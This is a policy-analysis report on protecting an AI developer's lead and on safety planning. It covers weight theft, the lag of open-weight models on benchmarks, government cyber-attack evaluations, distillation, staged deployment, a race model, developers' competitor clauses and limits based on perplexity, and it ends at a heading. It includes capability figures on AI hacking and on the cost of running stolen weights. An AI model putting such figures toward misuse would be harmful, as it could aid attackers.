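Stolen weights are useless without computing power, which is one reason to worry less about theft. Advanced AI chips are expensive, and a thief with few of them can run only a few copies of the model. Training a better model takes far more chips. On this view, a developer with large data centres would stay well ahead of most thieves even after a theft.

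RAND considers the barrier to using stolen weights low. Besides the weights, a thief needs only the computing power to run the model and a description of its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. The architecture is harder to protect than the weights, and a thief might be able to work it out from them. RAND put the cost of running a frontier model in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). At that price, $1,000 would buy at least 150 million words. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, an expense a thief avoids. Newer models may cost more to run, and a thief wouldn't have the developer's efficient systems, but running a stolen model would still cost far less than training one.

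The smallest setup that can usefully run a stolen model isn't large. The weights have to fit into the memory of the chips that run the model. Nvidia's H200, an AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them can hold a terabyte of weights and still have a little memory left for the model to work in. A criminal group could buy or rent such a server.

If model weights are stolen or leaked, a shortage of chips protects the developer's lead much better than it protects the public from misuse. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs long, repeated conversations with a model that doesn't refuse, and one server can provide them. A company or government that wants to automate AI research needs many copies running at once, plus more chips for their experiments.

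The need for chips to run a stolen model doesn't always protect the developer's lead, because a powerful state or a rival developer may already have large data centres. A thief with hardly any chips can also publish the weights, and everyone who downloads them can then run the model on their own chips.

It makes sense to test a plan against at least two kinds of thief, a criminal group with a few servers and a rival state that can run thousands of copies. In both cases, the developer can't withdraw the stolen copy. If the thief is the criminal group, the developer still has most of its lead and can continue to test each new model before building the next. If it is the rival state, the developer may no longer have time for those tests. The plan should assume the rival state unless the developer has good evidence that it can keep such a state out, and in 2026 Anthropic doesn't claim that any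 developer can.

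## Measuring how long a lead lasts

A rival that builds its own model takes longer to catch up than one that steals the leader's, and the leader's time for tests and repairs depends on the difference. The lag is the time between a capability first appearing in a leading closed model, whose weights the developer keeps, and its appearing in an open-weight or foreign model. Estimates made in 2026 range from about two months to about ten, mostly because people measured different things, so anyone using one in a correction plan has to know what was measured.

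### Months and points

The gap in months is how long ago a closed model first reached the best open model's score. The gap in points is the best closed score minus the best open score on the same day.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models in both days and points for 3 December 2026, using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese developer Moonshot, led the open models with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model by 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, which was 31 points more than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

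When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days. It then grew by a day every day, because nobody released a better open model. The gap in points, by contrast, changes only when someone releases a better model, open or closed.

Measuring a lead in months can also hide a sudden jump in capability. When a closed developer releases a far stronger model, the gap in points widens at once, but the lag in months doesn't change, because it depends on when closed models passed the score that open models have since matched. A four-month lag therefore means that open developers took four months to match an earlier model. Nobody can measure how long they will take to match the newest one until they have done it.

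Interpreting a lead in points requires knowing the scale. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). If one model has even odds on a task, a model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, or a 91 percent chance of solving it. Other indexes use other scales, so a gap of 31 points on one can't be compared with a gap of 31 on another.

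### Britain's tests of hacking ability

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed American models.

The first part used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a program or attacking a website. Eighteen of the tasks were suitable for people with a technical background but little security experience, and eight were suitable for experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

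GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Opus came out on 5 February 2026 and GLM on 16 June, a lag of 131 days. The two models were comparable at all four levels of difficulty, which is more convincing than equal averages because a model can reach the same average by doing better on easy tasks and worse on hard ones.

In the second part, the models had to carry out long attacks on simulated networks. One exercise has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, which puts its lag at almost seven months.

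AISI combined these results into an overall figure of four to seven months. It had measured six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag in hacking ability seems to have shrunk.

The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, although it got less far in each run. AISI rented the open models from other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

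AISI says it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they may be slightly better than its results suggest. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such exercises, and because a model might stall through lack of hacking skill or by losing track of a long plan. It also notes that the simulated networks have no defenders and that none of the results apply to other abilities.

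AISI also warned that the study couldn't predict whether open models would match the large jumps in hacking ability that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. A joint British and American test gave a partial answer in July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same 32-step attack on average, while GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, reached step 11. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. On a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code. The best models achieved this on about 20 of the flaws.

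### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025, it reported that the best open models had been three months, or about seven points, behind on average since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months, or eight points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of seven to eleven points. Eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

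The four-month figure depends on what counts as catching up. For each day, Epoch took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November. The uncertainty in both scores is larger than the difference, so Kimi could count as level. When Epoch required the open model to score higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

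Epoch uses a separate index for hacking ability. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on this index, about level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The leading closed models scored 171. Epoch's figures of three, four and six to seven months do not show that the gap is widening, because the last figure covers only hacking. Some of the scores on the hacking index also come from only a few tests.

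*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reported in late September that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, five months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.3 was still five points below Mythos Preview in October. Both descriptions can be right, because the paper is about whether a model can do something at all, while the index measures how well it does across many tests. If a danger begins as soon as a model can do the thing at all, Anthropic's measure is more useful for a correction plan.

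### Why the figures disagree

GLM-5.2 shows how much the lag depends on the test. The figures below compare it at release with closed models that came out earlier.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own account of its coding ability | Between Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) and Opus 4.8 | Two months or less |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Four months |
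| CAISI's tests across several fields | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | Six months |
| AISI's network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost seven months |

Even within one field, a lead can show up on one task and not on another. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding security flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8, but 54.4 percent on a test of turning flaws into working attacks, where Mythos 5 scored 78.0. A developer worried about attacks would badly underestimate its lead if it looked only at the first test.

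Easy tests also hide gaps between models. GLM-5.2 scored between 95 and 99 percent on CAISI's three mathematics tests, and nearly all the stronger closed models scored in the same range because the tests left little room for higher scores. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a single set of benchmarks should not be used to measure all models.

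Another reason is training aimed at the benchmarks themselves. If a test's questions are public, they may end up in a model's training data, and developers can train models on similar ones. A 2026 comparison measured this effect using nine benchmarks with public questions and eight with private ones. For each benchmark, it measured the time between a closed model first passing a certain score, usually a multiple of 5 percent, and an open model doing the same. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

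CAISI saw something similar with GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability above Opus 4.7, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test of rewriting programs in other languages. An earlier case is DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, which was 130 days behind on Raschka's public index. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) found that no open model had caught up with OpenAI's o1 on a private set of unusual machine-learning tasks eleven months after o1's first version appeared.

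Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. Some testers keep their questions secret from the developer by renting the open model from another company, whose setup may make it perform slightly worse. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers, and still found the weakness in coding. The private figures are probably closer to the truth for unfamiliar work, but it is hard to say how much closer.

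The studies also disagree on the trend. The comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the lag had grown since January 2025 on both public and private tests, whereas AISI found that it had shrunk for hacking. This may be because open developers improved faster at hacking than at other things. A plan that depends on the trend should use one measured for the specific danger it addresses.

All these figures leave out unreleased closed models. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, tests it until April and then releases it, and an open model matches it in August. The published lag is four months, but the developer had the capability for seven. A developer's real lead over open models is therefore often longer than the figures suggest, though testing before release uses up part of it. Epoch AI says its figures may be too low because of unreleased models and weaker results on private benchmarks.

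### Foreign models that stay closed

An open-weight model that catches up gives everyone the capability, while a closed foreign model gives it only to its developer and perhaps that developer's government. The foreign developer can still repair or withdraw its model, but a developer in another country can't force it to. Someone worried about terrorists therefore needs to know how far open models lag behind the leader, and someone worried about a race between states also needs to know how far closed foreign models lag.

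Among released models, the two lags were about the same in spring 2026. Qwen 3.6 Plus, which the Chinese company Alibaba offers only as an online service, scored 149.1 on Epoch's index. Z.ai's open GLM-5.1, which came out a week later, scored 149.9. But the index would miss a stronger Chinese model that only its makers or their government can use, because outsiders couldn't test it. Planners should therefore treat the lag to foreign closed models as the less certain of the two, and possibly the shorter.

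Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. That is more than double the three-month lag Epoch reports for open models over nearly the same period, which seems odd because most leading open models are now Chinese. Part of the reason is probably that, until mid-2024, the best open models were American and Chinese developers were much further behind.

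A developer's nearest rival may be a domestic company with a closed model, so a developer six months ahead of every open model could still have no lead over a company in the same city. Mantell and Stewart reported that in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon equalled Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's general index, about six weeks after Fable came out. Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place.

### Distillation

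One way to catch up is distillation. The developer sends many questions and tasks to a stronger "teacher" model, collects its answers, and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, with the grades used as rewards in reinforcement learning. Distillation costs much less than working out how to produce such answers from scratch. Companies often use it legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

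In the disputed cases, one company distills another's model without permission. According to Just Security, Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which wouldn't look unusual for a busy customer. The companies that supplied the accounts also mixed unrelated requests in with the distillation requests, and when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

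It's unclear how much this shortens the lag. Just Security, which argues for sanctions against the three developers, concedes that outsiders can't easily measure how much a student model gains, and that the gain probably depends on the skill and on how well the developer uses the data. Claims about particular models are often guesses. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. If so, Z.ai did it less than eight weeks after GPT-5.5 came out. Z.ai didn't respond to Axios, and nobody has confirmed the claim.

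Distillation makes the lag depend partly on the leading developer's choices. Outsiders can't collect answers from a model they can't use, so a developer delays copying by keeping its model private or offering it only to customers whose identity it has checked. Once a model is on general sale, developers can slow distillation but have not been able to stop it. The copy may also pick up the original model's abilities without its refusals, which would make it less safe.

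### Limits on access to chips

Distillation reduces the computing power a developer needs, but the developer still needs a lot. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Chinese developers have made up some of the difference by renting American chips in other countries, because export controls blocked them from importing the best chips but not from using them remotely.

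A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this practice. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026), the rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), cited unnamed sources who said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

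Slower releases would lengthen the lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose Moonshot's models are always two months behind when they come out, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was, and no other open developer does better. With a release every six months, the lag climbs from two months to eight before the next model resets it, and averages

2 + 6/2 = 5 months

With a release every twelve months, it climbs to fourteen and averages

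2 + 12/2 = 8 months

With fewer chips, each model might also be further behind at release, which would add to both figures.

The real effect could be much smaller. Moonshot's estimate assumes the company loses all its remote access, and Just Security describes how Chinese companies got around earlier controls by smuggling chips, setting up new subsidiaries and carrying training data to data centres abroad. The rule was only two weeks old when Raschka took his measurements, so they provide almost no evidence of its effect.

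It doesn't restrict American companies that publish weights, either. Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December, and two days later Raschka put it 177 days behind the closed frontier. If every Chinese open model had disappeared that day, open models would have gone from about three months behind to about six.

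## A rival's release and the collapse of staged deployment

A developer with a dangerous model can release it in stages. It might start with a few organisations it trusts, then add customers whose identity it has checked, and open it to everyone once the early users stop finding serious problems. There can also be stages before any customer has access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

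Staged deployment lets a developer find its model's faults while few people depend on it, and it keeps a dangerous capability away from people who would misuse it. If a rival releases a model that helps attackers equally well, holding the first model back no longer stops them, but a trial with a few hundred users is still a good way to find out whether the model flatters people or deletes their files.

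Staged deployment delays general access to a dangerous capability and gives the developer time to find faults in its own model. During the delay, the developer earns less from the model and learns less from users, and its customers can move to the rival. Managers could previously justify the delay by pointing to the danger of general access. After the rival's release, that danger exists whatever they do, so they are tempted to skip the remaining stages, including those that would have revealed faults in their own model. The developer still has sole control of its weights and can still test, withdraw or halt the model, but each of these steps now loses it more business and does less to limit the danger.

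### Closed and open releases

How much the careful developer loses depends on whether the rival keeps its weights private. If they are private, the rival can still withdraw the model, or a regulator can order it to, so staged deployment is weakened but can recover. Suppose the rival launches a model in March and withdraws it in May after a serious attack. The careful developer will have helped make the capability scarce again if it kept to its own stages, but not if it rushed out an equivalent in April, which would now be the most dangerous model on sale.

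After a rival's open release, the developer cannot recover staged deployment for that capability, although it can still stage the deployment of its next, more capable model.

A closed rival may take more business from the careful developer than an open one, because many customers would rather buy a finished service than run a large model on their own servers. The open rival still does more lasting damage, so a plan that works after one kind of release may fail after the other.

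### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used game theory to work out how much safety competing teams would give up. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If that team's safety level is s, the chance of disaster is 1 − s.

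Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 minus what the paper calls enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 the team doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability. Team A has a capability of 0.9, Team B has 0.6, and the enmity between them is 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is only 0.1. B can beat that with a safety level just below 0.5, which gives it almost a 50 percent chance of a safe win, worth almost 0.5. Letting A win is worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to B, so B takes the risk and wins.

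A does better with a safety level of 0.6, which raises its score to 0.3. Now B can win only with a safety level below 0.3, so winning is worth less than 0.3 to it. Letting A win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so B has no reason to take the risk. A wins, with a 40 percent chance of disaster. For two teams that know each other's capability, the leader's safety level works out as

lead / enmity = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6

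with a maximum of 1.

Now suppose B's capability rises to 0.8. A's lead shrinks to 0.1, its safety level falls to 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, and the chance of disaster doubles to 80 percent. A is as capable as before and still wins, but it would lose if it took the same precautions with B so close behind.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, they found that the danger also rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities, or even about their own.

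The model leaves out a lot. It has one race with one winner, and each team chooses its safety level once, so nobody can learn from a small accident and slow down. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, whereas in reality the team in second place can also cause one by publishing its weights. Teams in the model also can't sign agreements, or steal or copy each other's work.

The model probably also exaggerates how much capability a team must give up to be safe. In the example, complete safety would require Team A to give up more capability than it has. By contrast, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. Monitoring is only one precaution, but a company that is a few months ahead could accept that overhead and stay in front. The model is best used to identify the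 direction of the pressure on teams when a lead shrinks, since it can't predict the actual risk.

### Two models that their developers held back

OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 because it worried that people would use its language model GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news and spam. In February it announced the 1.5-billion-weight model but published only a much smaller version. It published larger versions in May and August while it looked for signs of misuse.

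On 22 August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of the full-size model, built with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI published the original on 5 November and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

In its last 11 weeks, OpenAI's staged release therefore kept very little from anyone who wanted a model of that size. The rival's release did little harm because GPT-2 wasn't very dangerous. Two graduates couldn't afford to train a leading model today, but several companies that publish their models' weights can.

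Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had higher stakes, because the model was far better at hacking than earlier ones. Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Some contractors gained access without permission. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed later that month, so Anthropic had the only closed model this capable for just a few weeks.

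It took about five months for an open model, GLM-5.3, to come close. So the restriction could have given defenders up to five months before attackers could download something similar, if OpenAI's safeguards kept attackers from getting the same help from GPT-5.5. That is a useful head start for an organisation that can repair its software in a few weeks, but not for a hospital that updates its equipment once a year.

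By August, Anthropic was staging its releases differently, using filters to separate the public Claude Fable 5 from the restricted Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic therefore lost less revenue by waiting, since it could sell the model to everyone while restricting its most dangerous uses. But the restriction depended on how well the filters worked.

### A six-month rollout against two lags

A hypothetical developer plans to release a model with strong hacking ability in stages over six months. Estimates of the lag in hacking ability range from four to seven months, so the plan has to work at either extreme. The table counts time from the first restricted release.

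| Stage | If an open model matches it after four months | If an open model matches it after seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Months 0 to 2: organisations that maintain critical software | Attackers have no open equivalent | Attackers have no open equivalent |
| Months 2 to 4: customers whose identity the developer has checked | Attackers have no open equivalent | Attackers have no open equivalent |
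| Months 4 to 6: the public, with strict filters | Attackers can download an equivalent without filters | Attackers have no open equivalent |
| After month 6: the public, with ordinary filters | Attackers can still download an equivalent | Defenders have one more month |

If the rival lags by seven months, the developer finishes the rollout a month before the rival's release. If the rival lags by only four, the last stage no longer keeps the capability from attackers, although the strict filters still stop people from misusing the developer's own service.

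The difference is larger for the people repairing software. If it takes them two months to fix a flaw and get the repair to users, they have to find it at least two months before the open model arrives. That leaves

4 − 2 = 2 months, or 7 − 2 = 5 months

for finding flaws. At the shorter lag, only the organisations in the first stage can find flaws in time. The developer should therefore give the first places to those who can repair the most important software, even if other customers would pay more.

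Extra testing before the first release may use up some of this time, depending on how the rival is catching up. If the rival needs to copy answers from the released model, a two-month delay holds up the rival too, and the table stays the same. But a rival working independently will still finish on the same date, so the delay cuts a four-month lag to two and leaves defenders no time to find flaws, repair them and distribute the repairs.

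A competitor may release a closed model during the first stage of a developer's rollout, as happened with GPT-5.5. The developer can still continue the rollout, but it must decide whether to do so while customers leave. OpenAI and Anthropic both have written rules for situations like this.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

The "Marginal risk" section of OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company lower its requirements for a High or Critical capability if it can confirm that another developer has produced a model with that capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which the framework defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

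The reasoning is that safeguards achieve less once people can get the same help elsewhere. A strict filter on one service mostly inconveniences honest users if attackers have already downloaded an equivalent model with no filter.

Usefully, a rival's release doesn't change how OpenAI rates its own models. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. That baseline stays fixed however many dangerous models other companies publish, so OpenAI can't use a more dangerous world as a reason to call its own model harmless. It has to admit that the model is at the High threshold and then defend any weaker safeguards.

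The conditions are less demanding than they look. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train away its refusals, so a developer can easily keep its safeguards stronger than such a rival's. The limit on overall risk is more demanding, but several companies could each meet it while together adding significant risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival's release raises the yearly chance of a major attack to 10 percent. If four other developers then relax their safeguards and each adds one percentage point, the chance rises to 14 percent, though each can call its own contribution small.

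The people who apply the clause also feel the competitive pressure. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Requiring a public announcement helps, because outsiders can then argue with OpenAI's reasoning.

The competitor clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may not survive in its present form. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, Constantin reported, the company was rewriting it. OpenAI was still using the framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* rated a model Critical for the first time. The rating was for the model's ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Later that month, OpenAI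 announced that it was working on another framework, to codify safety cases for training. Anyone testing a plan that depends on the competitor clause should check whether the rewritten Preparedness Framework keeps it.

### Anthropic's conditional promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to require stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain capability threshold, whatever Anthropic's competitors did. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still plans, for example, to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. But its firmest promises to delay a model now depend on what its competitors do.

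The promises below are from version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically accelerate AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
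| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' safeguards, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor close behind has weak safeguards | No specific commitment, but it would "strongly consider" a pause |

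The last row describes this section's shock. A single careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from both of its firm promises to delay, because Anthropic is no longer clearly ahead and not every competitor has strong safeguards. Anthropic may still choose to wait, but a correction plan can't depend on that.

The two companies' rules also differ in what happens when a company is unsure what its rivals are doing. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has acted before it can relax its safeguards, so they stay in place if it is unsure. Anthropic's promises to delay apply only if it has good evidence about its competitors, so without that evidence they may not bind it. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack this evidence and will have to use its judgement. Evidence about a foreign developer that keeps its best models secret will be especially hard to get.

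Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change when it explained version 3.0. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported gave unclear results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Government action on safety had also been slow, and Anthropic thought one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone.

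Anthropic's main argument is that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will lead the field, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument if the careful company would have made the difference. But any company that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can use the same argument, and if they all do, nobody slows down. Two such companies would behave much like the teams in the race model.

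Anthropic also admitted that the situation it feared had not yet arisen when it loosened its promises. Its own experience gives some reason to doubt that it needed to act so soon. It had introduced its ASL-3 safeguards alone and without an unreasonable burden, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. On the other hand, promises that Anthropic would not have kept under pressure would have been worth little, and outsiders benefit from knowing in advance where the commitments end.

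The commitments can also change quickly. Anthropic published five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. Its board has to approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. But Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so anyone relying on a commitment might get no public warning before it is removed.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

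If each company's caution depends on what the others do, companies could try to agree on limits. OpenAI had already recommended shared safety principles for leading developers in *AI progress and recommendations*. It went further on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) becomes relative to people. They acknowledged that competition between companies drives progress and prevents a concentration of power, and that countries increasingly see the most capable systems as vital.

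*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal's two principles. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman argued that the rules have to be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and wrote that OpenAI's pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost".

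A shared limit requires a common measure, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed perplexity eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. Developers usually report its logarithm. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones.

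Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities to appear at scores between about 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects current ways of checking a model's alignment to get worse in that range. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal that developers commit to not crossing a limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

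Davidmanheim objected that scores from different companies aren't comparable, because Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same 100 words equally well, with a total error of 91 on the logarithmic scale. If one splits the words into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their scores are

91 / 130 = 0.70 and 91 / 180 ≈ 0.51

and the second model seems to be far past the limit. Developers could fix this by dividing the error by the number of characters instead of tokens. They would also have to test their models on the same text, and keep that text out of the training data.

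A problem that is harder to fix is that perplexity measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later training that teaches it to reason and carry out tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite coming out almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone, set just beyond GPT-4, would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years. Pachocki's proposal to combine perplexity with other measurements could cover this gap, but developers would have to agree on those too. Mowshowitz still considers perplexity useful and wants every leading developer to publish its scores, even if at first the scores can only show how fast each company is improving.

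Pachocki acknowledged that publishing scores also gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, that kind of knowledge made the race more dangerous, but the teams in the model couldn't make agreements. The benefit of publishing could easily outweigh the extra pressure if developers use the scores to agree on a limit and check that everyone keeps to it. Without an agreed limit, publishing the scores may only make the race closer.

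So far there is no agreement. According to Constantin, the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of what would constrain a developer today, but it is too harsh on the principle, since a rule against passing a threshold without proven safeguards would be a real limit if somebody enforced it.

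*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed voluntary safety commitments on 29 September, which gives the companies a starting point. Altman cited their agreement to develop standards and suggested that discussing perplexity could help. A limit shared by these companies would ease the pressure each faces from closed American rivals, which can match a new model within weeks. But Moonshot and Z.ai, which made the open models that came closest to Mythos Preview, did not sign. If they keep publishing weights at the same pace, a developer that keeps to the shared limit will still have only months before anyone can download a comparable model.

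## Algorithmic breakthroughs that turn a small step into a large one

A better training method can remove the protection of small steps, even without a thief or rival. Staged scaling assumes that a small increase in a model's inputs, mainly computing power, will make it only slightly more capable. With a better method, a developer could use slightly more computing power than last time and get a model far more capable than any it has tested.

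An algorithmic breakthrough that turns a small step into a large one makes steps unpredictable, and both staged scaling and corrigibility need predictable steps. The developer designed its tests for a weaker model, so they may be too easy to reveal what the new one can do. If the developer acts in time, it can still withdraw the model.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines its growth between two models as how many times more computation the developer would have needed to match the newer model using the older model's algorithms. If the newer model used twice the computation and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown by a factor of 2 × 2 = 4.

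Anthropic's 2024 policy used a fourfold increase in effective compute as a checkpoint for new tests, a rule it has since replaced. Suppose a developer with the same rule plans to double its training computation. With its existing algorithms, it would stay well short of the checkpoint. But if its researchers also adopt a method that is five times as efficient, the step is

2 × 5 = 10

and the developer passes the checkpoint in the middle of a training run that it thought was too small to need one.

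It helps to convert the fivefold gain into months of ordinary progress. According to Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report, the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A fivefold gain is about 2.32 halvings, so it would normally take

2.32 × 8 ≈ 19 months

A newer estimate, from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, is that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a fivefold gain takes

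log 5 / log 6 ≈ 0.9 years

or about 11 months. Either way, the developer gets in one step what it would otherwise have reached over a year or so, with several rounds of tests along the way.

### How large and how smooth the gains have been

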